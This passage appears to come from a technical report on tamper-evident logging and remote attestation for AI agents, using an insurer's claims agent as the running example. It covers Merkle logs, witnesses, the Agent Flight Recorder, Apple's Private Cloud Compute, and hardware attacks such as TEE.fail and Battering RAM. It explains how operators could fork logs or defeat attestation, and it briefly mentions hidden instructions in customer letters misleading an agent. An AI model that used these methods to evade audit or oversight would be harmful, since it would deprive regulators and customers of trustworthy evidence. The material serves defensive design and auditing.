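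Suppose a reader has entry 3 and a signed tree head, and wants to check that the entry is in the log. The log supplies an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: 4, 1-2 and 5-8. The reader then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3.
2. Combine the result with 4 to get 3-4.
3. Combine that with 1-2 to get 1-4.
4. Combine that with 5-8 to get the root, and compare it with the signed one.

If somebody has changed entry 3, the roots won't match. Laurie and colleagues also put different bytes in front of entries and pairs of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

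Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes. With a hash chain, a reader who had only the latest hash would have to work through every entry after the third.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The reader kept yesterday's root, which was the hash of 1-4 and 5-6. The log supplies the hashes 1-4, 5-6 and 7-8. The reader combines 1-4 with 5-6 and gets yesterday's root. Then they combine 5-6 with 7-8 to get 5-8, and 1-4 with 5-8 to get today's root. Both roots come from the same 1-4 and 5-6, so the first six entries haven't changed. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

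If the insurer kept the claims agent's log in a Merkle tree, a customer could verify the entry about their own claim without reading anyone else's. If the insurer later removed the entry, it could not give a valid consistency proof to anyone who had kept an earlier root.

### Split views and witnesses

These proofs can't reveal that another reader has been shown a different log, because they only compare the log with tree heads that the same reader has seen. Suppose the insurer keeps two versions of its log, and entry 3 records a payment of £18,000 in one and £1,800 in the other. The insurer always shows the first to the customer and the second to the regulator, and each passes every check. This is a *split view*, also called a fork or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent it, and say readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until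 other mechanisms exist.

Readers can expose a split view by comparing tree heads. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that something is wrong, and the operator can't deny its own signatures. But the customer and the regulator may never compare the tree heads they receive.

A *witness* is an independent party that makes this comparison for everyone. It stores the last tree head it signed. When it receives a new one from the log, it asks for a consistency proof and signs the new tree head only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any tree head without enough witness signatures.

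Readers need to require signatures from more than half of the witnesses. Suppose there are three witnesses and readers require two signatures. To maintain two versions, the insurer needs four signatures, so at least one witness has to sign both versions, which an honest witness won't do. With four witnesses and still only two required signatures, the insurer could show one version to two of them and the other version to the other two, and nobody would notice.

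Witnesses do very little work, since they store one root per log and check a few hundred bytes at a time. They don't read the entries, so they will sign a tree head even if the entries are false.

### How inconsistent logs happen in practice

Several certificate logs have signed contradictory histories, apparently by accident. In 2016, Izenpe, a Spanish log operator, used its real signing key for a test log, which created a split view. Izenpe lost its status as a log operator, according to the Certificate Transparency project's timeline.

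On 28 February 2017, an outage of Amazon's storage service interrupted backups of a Certificate Transparency log run by the security company Venafi. When the log restarted that evening, it loaded a backup almost five hours old and signed a tree head that contradicted the log's later history. The wrong tree head was online for about two minutes and reached nine of the programs that monitor the logs. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that the log couldn't supply a valid consistency proof between its trees of 90,161 and 90,167 entries.

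Venafi said it had lost no certificates. Ben Laurie argued that the log could stay if Venafi proved this, because the log would have met the intent of the system. Ayer disagreed, because a log can't take back a signed tree head and every monitor that saw this one would keep raising the alarm. Ayer's argument is more convincing, because automatic checks are a large part of the system's value and a list of excused contradictions would be useful to a dishonest operator.

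That failure ended the log. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists it among 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, grouped by cause, 16 of which ended a log. Only one began with a security compromise, in which DigiCert (2020) shut down a log because attackers might have obtained its signing key. At least twelve came from the way the software stored entries or merged them into the tree. A company that runs a tamper-evident log should therefore expect most alarms to come from its own mistakes, and it needs a way to investigate them that doesn't assume an attack.

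### One flipped bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, computed the root of the first 65,569,149 entries in Yeti 2022, another DigiCert log. The result didn't match the signed root. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes tracing the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was missing from the tree. Ayer then flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until the result matched a hash in the tree. The two hashes, which Ayer posted on a mailing list, differ only in the last bit of the first byte.

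 A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before DigiCert signed the tree head.

Nobody could repair the log. DigiCert would have needed a certificate with exactly the faulty hash, and finding one is infeasible. Signing a corrected root would have produced two different tree heads for the same number of entries, as a split view does. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that the browser would retire the log on 21 July and stressed that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault.

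Web users noticed nothing, because certificates carry timestamps from several logs and browsers need only one of those logs to still be in good standing. An insurer with a single log has no such backup. It could keep a second log, or plan how to close a damaged log and start a new one whose first entry contains the old root and an explanation. It could also recompute the hashes from the stored entries before signing each root, which would catch a flipped bit while it is still easy to fix.

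### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certification authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates, its private key and the ability to intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

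All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't start investigating until 3 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first one. Outsiders had to point them out, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent to its vulnerability programme before others picked up a third on a mailing list.

This is embarrassing for Cloudflare, which runs a certificate log and sells customers a warning service for this problem. The company lists three failures of its own. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, its filters couldn't handle the many legitimate certificates, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because of the resulting noise. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but it can't detect every kind of interception.

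Luck also played a part in the discovery. Most programs that use the service don't require certificates to be logged, so these would still have worked if Fina had left them out of the logs.

The insurer could make the same mistake with a perfectly protected log if no program compares the logged payments with the limit.

### Eight fields for each action

The Agent Flight Recorder is about 1,500 lines of Python that intercept an agent's tool calls. For each action, it records eight fields. For the large payment on claim 4471, they might look like this:

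| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Pay £18,000 on claim 4471 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their version and their verdict | Over £2,000, so ask an adjuster |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw | Adjuster 12, at 09:01 |
| Execution | The exact command or request | The payment request to the bank |
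| Effects | The response or the resulting change | The bank's confirmation |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents used, and whether this was a test or a live system | The claim form and the policy |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The version running that morning |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

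Recording intent separately from execution is useful because the two can differ. If the model proposed £1,800 and the bank received a request for £18,000, the fault lies in the software between them. The approval field is weaker evidence, since software could fill in an adjuster's name without asking the adjuster. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore recommends that approvers sign the specific action.

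The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. Its designers argue that reasoning varies between model versions and raises privacy problems, and that the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. Omitting it makes sense for a record of actions, but an investigator may want the reasoning to find out why the agent wrongly refused a claim.

### Epochs and anchors

The recorder stores the full content of each action, the *payload*, separately from a short record that contains the payload's hash. The short records form a hash chain. After a fixed number of them, say 100, the recorder closes an *epoch* and builds a Merkle tree from its records. It then combines the tree's root M with the result of the previous epoch:

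R(t) = H( M(t), R(t − 1) )

The recorder publishes the 32-byte R(t) as the anchor on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. A small program on the blockchain, called a contract, stores R(t) with the epoch's number, the sender's address and the time. No content from the log goes on the blockchain.

An auditor checking the £18,000 payment needs its short record, a proof of seven hashes and the previous epoch's result. The auditor computes R(t) from these and compares it with the anchor. Reading the content also requires the payload and its decryption key. Each payload has its own key, so the insurer can disclose three actions out of a thousand. But the recorder derives these keys from one key for the whole epoch, so erasing a single customer's data means replacing that key too.

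The auditor also has to know which contract is the real one. If the insurer gives the customer one contract address and the regulator another, it can maintain a split view with both versions properly anchored. The designers suggest publishing the address in a signed statement. This works only if everyone sees the same statement, so the insurer should file the address with its regulator before any dispute.

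### What each layer detects

The designers tested the recorder by adding one layer at a time, a method called ablation. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often the checks noticed:

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
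| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain doesn't detect tampering with the last entry, one position in ten, because no later entry contains its hash. The Merkle tree covers that entry once the epoch closes. Neither detects a fork, because each version of the history is valid by itself. Only a comparison with the anchors reveals the fork. There were no false alarms.

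The 90% figure overstates how well hash chains work, because the test evidently didn't recompute the later hashes after each change, as a competent forger would. The same forger could rebuild an unanchored Merkle tree. The first three columns would therefore be close to zero against anyone who controls all the insurer's files, and the anchor provides nearly all the protection.

### Costs and the exposure window

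The price depends mainly on how often the recorder publishes an anchor. The designers measured the computing work for 100 anchors on a test network and calculated the fees at assumed prices. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, one anchor would cost about $6.89. On a cheaper chain that processes transactions itself and settles them on Ethereum, it would cost about a fifth of a cent. For 100,000 events at one event per second, this gives:

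| Events per epoch | Exposure window | Cheaper chain | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The exposure window is the time it takes to fill an epoch. Until the anchor is on the blockchain, someone who takes over the machine can rewrite the events in that epoch. The figures don't include the blockchain's confirmation time, and fees change constantly.

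The claims agent produces about 50,000 events a day. With 100 events per epoch, anchoring would cost roughly $420 a year on the cheaper chain and $1.26 million on Ethereum. An epoch would take about three minutes to fill on average, but much longer at night, when few claims arrive. The insurer should therefore close each epoch after a fixed time, such as five minutes, even if it holds fewer than 100 events.

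The recorder slows the agent down very little. It adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which already takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures include plain logging. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close the epoch and sign the anchor. Even that is short compared with the time a model takes to reply, and a finished product could do this work in the background.

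### How much the tests show

Most of the tests used artificial events from a program that imitates an agent. The designers also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, but these contained only 38 events, less than half an epoch, and none involved approval or delegation. The speed results probably apply to real agents, because hashing takes about the same time whatever the data mean. It is much less clear whether the eight fields would be complete and correct in a real company, where dozens of tools report results differently.

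The search results need similar caution. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search of the recorder's fields returned only that one. The designers planted the incident and wrote the queries. An ordinary database with the same fields but no hashes would presumably have done equally well.

The most important missing test is a comparison with simpler ways to place evidence outside the operator's control, such as signed digests or timestamps. The designers leave this to future work. Their results show that anchoring on a cheap blockchain is affordable, but not that it's better than the alternatives.

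### Actions and payloads the anchors can't protect

Anchors don't make a log complete. They reveal a missing epoch, because it leaves a gap in the sequence, but not an action that bypassed the recorder. The designers suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it started, which would make it harder for the operator to switch off the recording. As with any log, an intruder who takes over the machine can also write false entries, and the recorder will anchor them like any others.

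The anchors also can't restore lost data. If a fire or a dishonest administrator destroys the payloads and no other copy exists, the blockchain shows only that a log existed. The payloads therefore need a protected copy, for example in write-once storage that another organisation controls.

Finally, the operator decides when to send the anchors. It could hold one back for an hour, edit the events, publish the result and blame the delay on a network fault. The times on the blockchain reveal the delay, but only to someone who checks them, and Cloudflare's experience suggests that we can't assume anyone will. The designers propose that operators put down a deposit that anyone who proves a fraud can claim, which would give outsiders a reason to check. They haven't built this yet, and it would reward people only for frauds that the published evidence can prove.

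### The IETF agent audit trail draft

A common log format would make such checks easier, since auditors could use the same software for every company. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal is one person's submission and has no official standing. Its August 2026 version requires a hash chain but makes signatures and outside timestamps optional.

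The best idea in Sharif's draft is that high-risk AI systems must record a decision before any payment, message or database change, and are expected to record the result afterwards. A log entry about a payment check doesn't prove that the check came first if it was written only after the payment. If the first record exists and the second doesn't, an investigator knows that something went wrong in between. The Agent Flight Recorder puts the decision and the result into one event, so a crash during a payment might leave no trace of it.

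The draft is less strict about who writes the log. At its two lowest trust levels, the agent may record its own actions. At higher levels, the draft recommends, but doesn't require, that a separate component record them. In a rival IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge them. This doesn't stop an insurer that runs the platform from forging entries, and AGTP-LOG leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

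Sharif doesn't use Merkle trees, so an auditor who wants to verify one record has to process the whole session. At the end of each session, the software computes a hash of all its records. The draft recommends storing this hash in a separate append-only system, such as a blockchain or timestamp service. If the insurer ignores the recommendation, it can rewrite a session and recompute everything. The hash also doesn't exist until the session ends, so records in long sessions are exposed for longer.

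The draft's legal claims are unreliable. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, although the EU had postponed them a few weeks earlier. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

### When a witness or a timestamp is enough

The easiest outside evidence to obtain is a timestamp. A timestamp authority signs any hash it receives, together with the current time. The insurer could send it the root of each epoch, which would prove that the root existed by that time. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is negligible once every few minutes.

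But a timestamp authority doesn't compare the hashes it signs. The insurer could prepare two versions of its log, get timestamps for both, and decide later which one to show. It would have to plan this before it knew which entries would matter, so timestamps still prevent the more likely fraud, in which a company rewrites its log after a complaint. A witness prevents both, because it stores the previous root and signs a new one only if the two are consistent.

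| Outside evidence | Exposes a later rewrite | Exposes two versions prepared in advance | Whom outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots sent to an auditor | Yes | Only if others ask the auditor | The auditor |
| Timestamps | Yes | No | The timestamp authority |
| Witnessed log | Yes | Yes, if readers require more than half of the witnesses | Most of the witnesses |
| Blockchain anchors | Yes | Yes, if everyone uses the same contract | The computers that run the blockchain |

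The Agent Flight Recorder paper accepts that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that timestamps or a public log may be better if both sides have agreed on an auditor. It recommends a blockchain for disputes between parties that never agreed on anyone to trust. A blockchain does help in these disputes, but less than it seems to, because the parties still have to agree on the right contract and on access to the payloads.

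Witnesses are probably the better choice for the claims agent. Insurers already have a regulator, which could name three organisations to witness the logs of every insurer in the country. Customers wouldn't have to agree to anything in advance or understand blockchains.

The case for a blockchain is stronger when agents from different companies deal with each other without a contract, such as when the claims agent hires an unfamiliar repair firm's agent to assess a damaged roof. Even then, the two agents could exchange signed roots at the start and end of the job. Neither company could later present a different history of the job without contradicting its own signature. A blockchain would add a date that neither company controls and an anchor that survives if one of them goes out of business.

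## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and attacks on attestation

Witnesses can show that nobody has rewritten a log, but not which software wrote it. Similarly, publishing a configuration doesn't prove that a server is using it. xAI can publish one system prompt and run another, and an intruder who controls a server can make it report the hashes of the approved files even if it is running others. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement of which software it started. Another machine can then check the statement.

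Apple uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that process AI requests too demanding for the models on iPhones, iPads and Macs. PCC is one of the most ambitious attempts to let the public check a running AI service. In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment to defeat comparable protections in Intel and AMD processors.

### Secure boot, measurement and attestation

A server starts in stages. A small program in the chip starts the firmware, the firmware starts the operating system, and the operating system starts the applications. With *secure boot*, each stage checks the signature on the next one and starts it only if the signature is valid. However, an outsider can't tell whether the check took place or which of several signed versions is running.

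*Measurement* adds a record. Each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it, and sends the hash to a register in the hardware. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only add to what is already there:

register(new) = H( register(old), hash of the component )

On the machine that runs the claims agent, the register might change as follows, with invented hashes:

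| Stage | Hash of the component | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | – | 0000 |
| Firmware | 41d2 | 8be0 |
| Operating system | c07a | 1f95 |
| Agent's software | 96e3 | d36c |

If someone changes the operating system, the register won't end at d36c. Malicious software can add more hashes, but it can't feasibly find one that brings the register back to d36c. Only a restart clears the register, and then the stages measure everything again.

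Attestation lets outsiders see the result. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The client, such as a phone, sends the server a random number.
2. The server's chip signs a report that contains the register's value, the random number and a public key belonging to the server. The chip's signing key should never leave the hardware.
3. The client verifies the signature using the chip maker's certificate and compares the register's value with a list of approved ones. The random number shows that the report is new.
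4. If everything matches, the client encrypts its data with the server's public key.

Cloud customers run their software on machines that belong to someone else. Many processors therefore offer a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, even from the hypervisor, the cloud company's software that runs several virtual machines on one server. All three can produce signed reports, a process called attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that attestation shows which code the machine loaded but doesn't show that the code is correct.

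### What an iPhone checks before it sends a request

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 design statement, describes servers, called nodes, built around Apple's own chips. Every program on a node must be on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nobody can extend the list while the node is running. Apple protects the integrity of the model files in a similar way.

Apple also records the measurements of each software release in a public, append-only log, similar to the logs of website certificates. The user's device encrypts each request so that only nodes whose measurements match a release in the log can decrypt it. Apple therefore can't process requests with an unlisted version, even briefly.

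Apple publishes the software images too, because a measurement means little to someone who has never seen the software. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools that let anyone run a release on a Mac and check that the log is consistent. Apple also released the source code of some important components and offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code on a node.

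However, the image may appear up to 90 days after the log entry, and until then a node can process requests with software that no outsider has inspected. The log still ensures that Apple can't remove a harmful release from the record unnoticed.

PCC nodes have no remote shell or debugging tools, so Apple's staff can't log in to one, even during an outage. There is no emergency account for changing a running node, so even an urgent fix has to be released as a new version and recorded in the log.

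An attacker who has compromised a few nodes might want to read a particular person's requests, such as a politician's. To prevent this, Apple sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address. Each request also carries a single-use credential that shows it is legitimate without identifying the user. The software that assigns requests to nodes therefore can't identify users or steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised node.

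### Apple's own keys and mistakes

Soon after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits argued in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, and writes the software on both the nodes and the phone that checks them. A dishonest Apple could certify a key stored on an ordinary computer, then use it to sign reports that describe a published release. The phone would accept these reports, and the public log would look normal.

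Apple's protection against this is mostly organisational. It takes high-resolution images of each node's components during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. The node gets its certificate only after these checks. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) reports the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over this provisioning system for the year to 30 April 2026. Anyone adding a fake node would have to get past all these people, which makes the fraud much less likely. But a phone can't verify any of these checks cryptographically, so users have to trust the people who did them.

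Mistakes in genuine software are a more ordinary danger. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the component that loads a node's configuration at start-up. In Apple's research environment, a researcher used the flaw to write files with full privileges and send the node's telemetry (the operating data it reports), including telemetry from the AI processing, to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, says an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network and that a new PCC release fixed the flaw.

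The vulnerable component was part of Apple's published software, so comparing measurements couldn't have revealed the flaw. Publication still helped, because the researcher found it with Apple's own tools, and the published source code showed that a validation step for part of this configuration did nothing.

### Logs that Apple chose not to keep

PCC nodes have no general-purpose log. Only data fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a node. The node deletes each request after answering it. Each time it restarts, it also replaces the encryption keys for its data storage, which makes any data left there unreadable.

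This protects users from careless engineers and from leaks, but it destroys evidence. If an intruder took over a node and restarted it, investigators couldn't read files the intruder had left in that storage. If a user complained about a dangerous answer, Apple would have no transcript to examine.

That is a reasonable choice for a personal assistant, because the user can keep the answer. But the claims agent makes decisions about other people's money, and a customer may need to show two years later why it refused a claim. The insurer could still fix the fields in advance, as Apple does. The agent's software might release only the claim number, the amount, the decision and the approver's name, and encrypt the full text so that only an outside auditor can read it. If the list of fields is part of the measured software, nobody can remove refusals from the list unnoticed.

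### PCC on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the most demanding requests would run on Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

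Apple added several protections for hardware that it doesn't make or guard:

- An append-only ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet.
- Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware that the rest of the check relies on.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from software that handles outside input.

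Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the software underneath the virtual machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of this software for that purpose.

The Google Cloud version didn't start with all of its protections. Apple said it would phase them in during a preview over the summer, so early preview users had less protection than the design describes. Apple also planned to publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme later in 2026.

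### Google's Private AI Compute and NVIDIA's processors

Google runs a similar service for its Gemini models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and a hardened version of Google's AI chips. As with PCC, nobody can open a shell on them, and relays run by other companies hide users' IP addresses.

At first, outsiders could verify much less of Google's system than of PCC. Google compared the servers' measurements with internal reference values and gave a secret key to servers whose measurements matched. The user's device then checked that a server had the key. Google published hashes of the server programs, but not the programs. It said it still had to let experts inspect the attestation evidence to reduce the threat of "undiscoverable modification". The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts of the system, including the source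 code of the server that receives requests and the restrictions on administrators' access.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company has published an updated technical brief, a public record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

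Google also plans to let the service keep context between sessions, in encrypted storage whose keys remain on users' devices. Encryption prevents the operator from reading this data, but doesn't by itself stop the operator from replacing it with an older copy. A service that keeps nothing between sessions avoids this risk because it has no old data to tamper with.

NVIDIA's newer graphics processors can protect data during AI processing and attest to their own state, so a company can combine their attestation reports with those of the main processor. NVIDIA provides this technology for PCC on Google Cloud.

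### What the claims agent's attestation would leave out

Suppose the insurer runs the claims agent in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server, and its regulator wants to check from outside that the payment limit is £2,000.

Ordinary attestation wouldn't be enough. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, documentation for software that trains models across several organisations, explains that attestation covers what the machine loads into memory at start-up, but not programs and data on the disk. In the earlier example, the insurer measured the agent's software, which brought the register to d36c, but the agent then reads the permission file from disk. If someone has changed the limit in that file from £2,000 to £200,000, the register still contains d36c, and the regulator still receives a genuine, correctly signed report.

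The insurer can fix this by adding the file to the measurement. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* describes a system that does something similar for applications on Intel's TDX. Some registers cover the operating system, and another receives a hash of the application's configuration before the machine gets its keys. For the claims agent, the additional register could contain the permission file and the assembled prompt, whose approved hashes are already in the insurer's configuration baseline:

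| Step | With the approved file | With the altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | 0000 |
| Add the permission file | 0d6f gives 5ab1 | 4c18 gives b306 |
| Add the system prompt | 9bf4 gives e72d | 9bf4 gives 20b9 |

A separate key server holds the credentials for the insurer's bank account and releases them only to a machine that reports both d36c and e72d. The agent can still start with the altered file, but it can't pay anyone. Attestation now prevents the oversized payments as well as revealing the change, provided nobody can alter the key server's list of approved values.

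If the agent rereads the permission file every hour, a measurement taken at start-up doesn't cover later changes. The agent should either read the file once and keep it in protected memory, or measure it again at each reading. Measuring it again also exposes temporary changes, because later measurements can't erase the effect of earlier ones on the register. If someone raises the limit for ten minutes and then restores the file, the register still ends up with a different value, as long as the agent read the file while the limit was raised.

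Someone also has to know what e72d means. The insurer may not want to publish its prompt, because the prompt could help people write fraudulent claims. The insurer can instead show the prompt and the permission file to the regulator, which can then compute the hashes.

Every approved change also produces a new value, which is inconvenient for files that change often. The insurer could instead measure only the two approvers' public keys, which the agent's software would use to check the signatures on the permission file. The regulator could then verify who can set the limit but could no longer verify the limit itself.

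| Component | In an ordinary start-up measurement? | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Not if the agent loads them from disk later | Hash them while loading |
| System prompt | Not if it is in a separate file | Measure the assembled prompt |
| Tool-permission file | No | Measure it before releasing the bank credentials |
| Serving configuration | Only the settings used at start-up | Measure the rest, and every later change |
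| Deployment pipeline | No, because it runs on other machines | Attest those machines, or check the build provenance |
| Audit log | No, because it changes constantly | Measure the logging software and anchor the entries |

The contents list of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on PCC services whose configuration can be updated while a node is running. A researcher who has checked the software still needs to know what those settings can do.

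Customers' letters aren't measured at all, so one with hidden instructions can mislead a perfectly attested agent.

If the insurer uses a model on a supplier's servers, attestation could help it verify which model it is using. The supplier would have to include the weights in the measurement, and someone the insurer trusts would have to confirm which hash belongs to which model.

### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

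Attestation depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret and its protected memory intact. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these protections. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's attestation |
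| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Result | Reading and changing protected memory | Recovering some protected data | Stealing attestation keys and other secret keys |
| Access needed | The server's motherboard | The server's memory | The server's memory and control of its operating system |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the price of the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. The upper figure is presumably WireTap's, because KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, gives a lower price for that attack's hardware.

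Intel (2025) confirms that Battering RAM gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. In principle, someone could use such access to raise the payment limit in the agent's memory after attestation had confirmed the right file. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer works normally at first and turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch".

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious attack on attestation. The researchers extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports about any software on any computer. They also took an NVIDIA attestation from one machine and presented it as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's check while running a language model chat interface with no protection, so a user would have believed the conversations were private.

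Secret, a blockchain that runs private contracts, gives every machine that validates its transactions the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking a single machine, which exposed the entire network's private data. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest processors, despite a recent feature meant to hide its encrypted memory.

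*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted value until the key changes, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel removed this variation when it raised the limit to 1 TB for servers.

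### Why Intel and AMD consider the attacks out of scope

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix the problem that TEE.fail exposed, SC Media reports. AMD's reason, given in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), is that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel likewise responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing out that both research teams assumed an attacker with direct access to the hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

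The companies had excluded physical attacks before anyone published these results, so they didn't add the exclusion in response. The exclusion also makes sense for many customers. If the insurer rents its server from a large cloud company, then an intruder in another country, the claims department and the insurer's own administrator all have no way to attach a device to it. A regulator could still use attestation to check the insurer, because the insurer doesn't have physical access to the machine.

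The regulator's position is much worse if the insurer owns the server, because the insurer then controls the operating system and can open the case whenever it likes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel, which is a real obstacle for an outsider with physical access but not for the owner. With considerable skill and under $1,000 of equipment, the insurer could show the regulator a £2,000 limit on payments the agent can make without approval while running a different limit. The equipment would cost less than a single payment at that limit. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, which would have made the same fraud far less attractive.

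The position is also awkward when the cloud company is the party being checked. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that customers trust the company as the host of the physical machine but distrust it as the operator of the hypervisor. The primer argues that the new attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access. That fairly describes what AMD promised, but many customers pay for a TEE because they don't want to trust the operator, whose technicians can reach both the hypervisor and the memory slots.

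Customers have some reason to worry even if their cloud company is trustworthy. If a key from any genuine Intel or AMD machine is accepted, an attacker could buy a similar server, extract its key at home and use the key to pose as a protected server in a well-guarded data centre. A remote attacker would still have to redirect the customer's connection to their own machine, but physical security at the real data centre wouldn't prevent the attack. Attestation therefore has to identify the machine that signed the report, as well as confirm that its processor is genuine.

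### Guarded data centres, proof of location and revoked keys

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the interposer. Apple is unusual in including physical attackers in PCC's threat model from the start. PCC's tamper switch is the kind of cover sensor that FIPS 140-3 requires at Level 3 and above. PCC also hides users' identities, which limits what anyone can gain from a single compromised node. The 2025 attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, not Apple's chips, but PCC on Google Cloud uses Intel's TDX.

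A client can also check where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* suggests that an organisation vouch for its machines alongside the chip maker. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks or, more strictly, a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. They report that several blockchain projects are introducing both. The thief's home server fails a check against such a list even though its key is genuine.

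These measures reintroduce the need to trust whoever operates the data centre or compiles the list. They work well for the claims agent on a rented server, because the cloud company has little reason to help the insurer deceive a regulator, but they don't help someone who suspects the cloud company.

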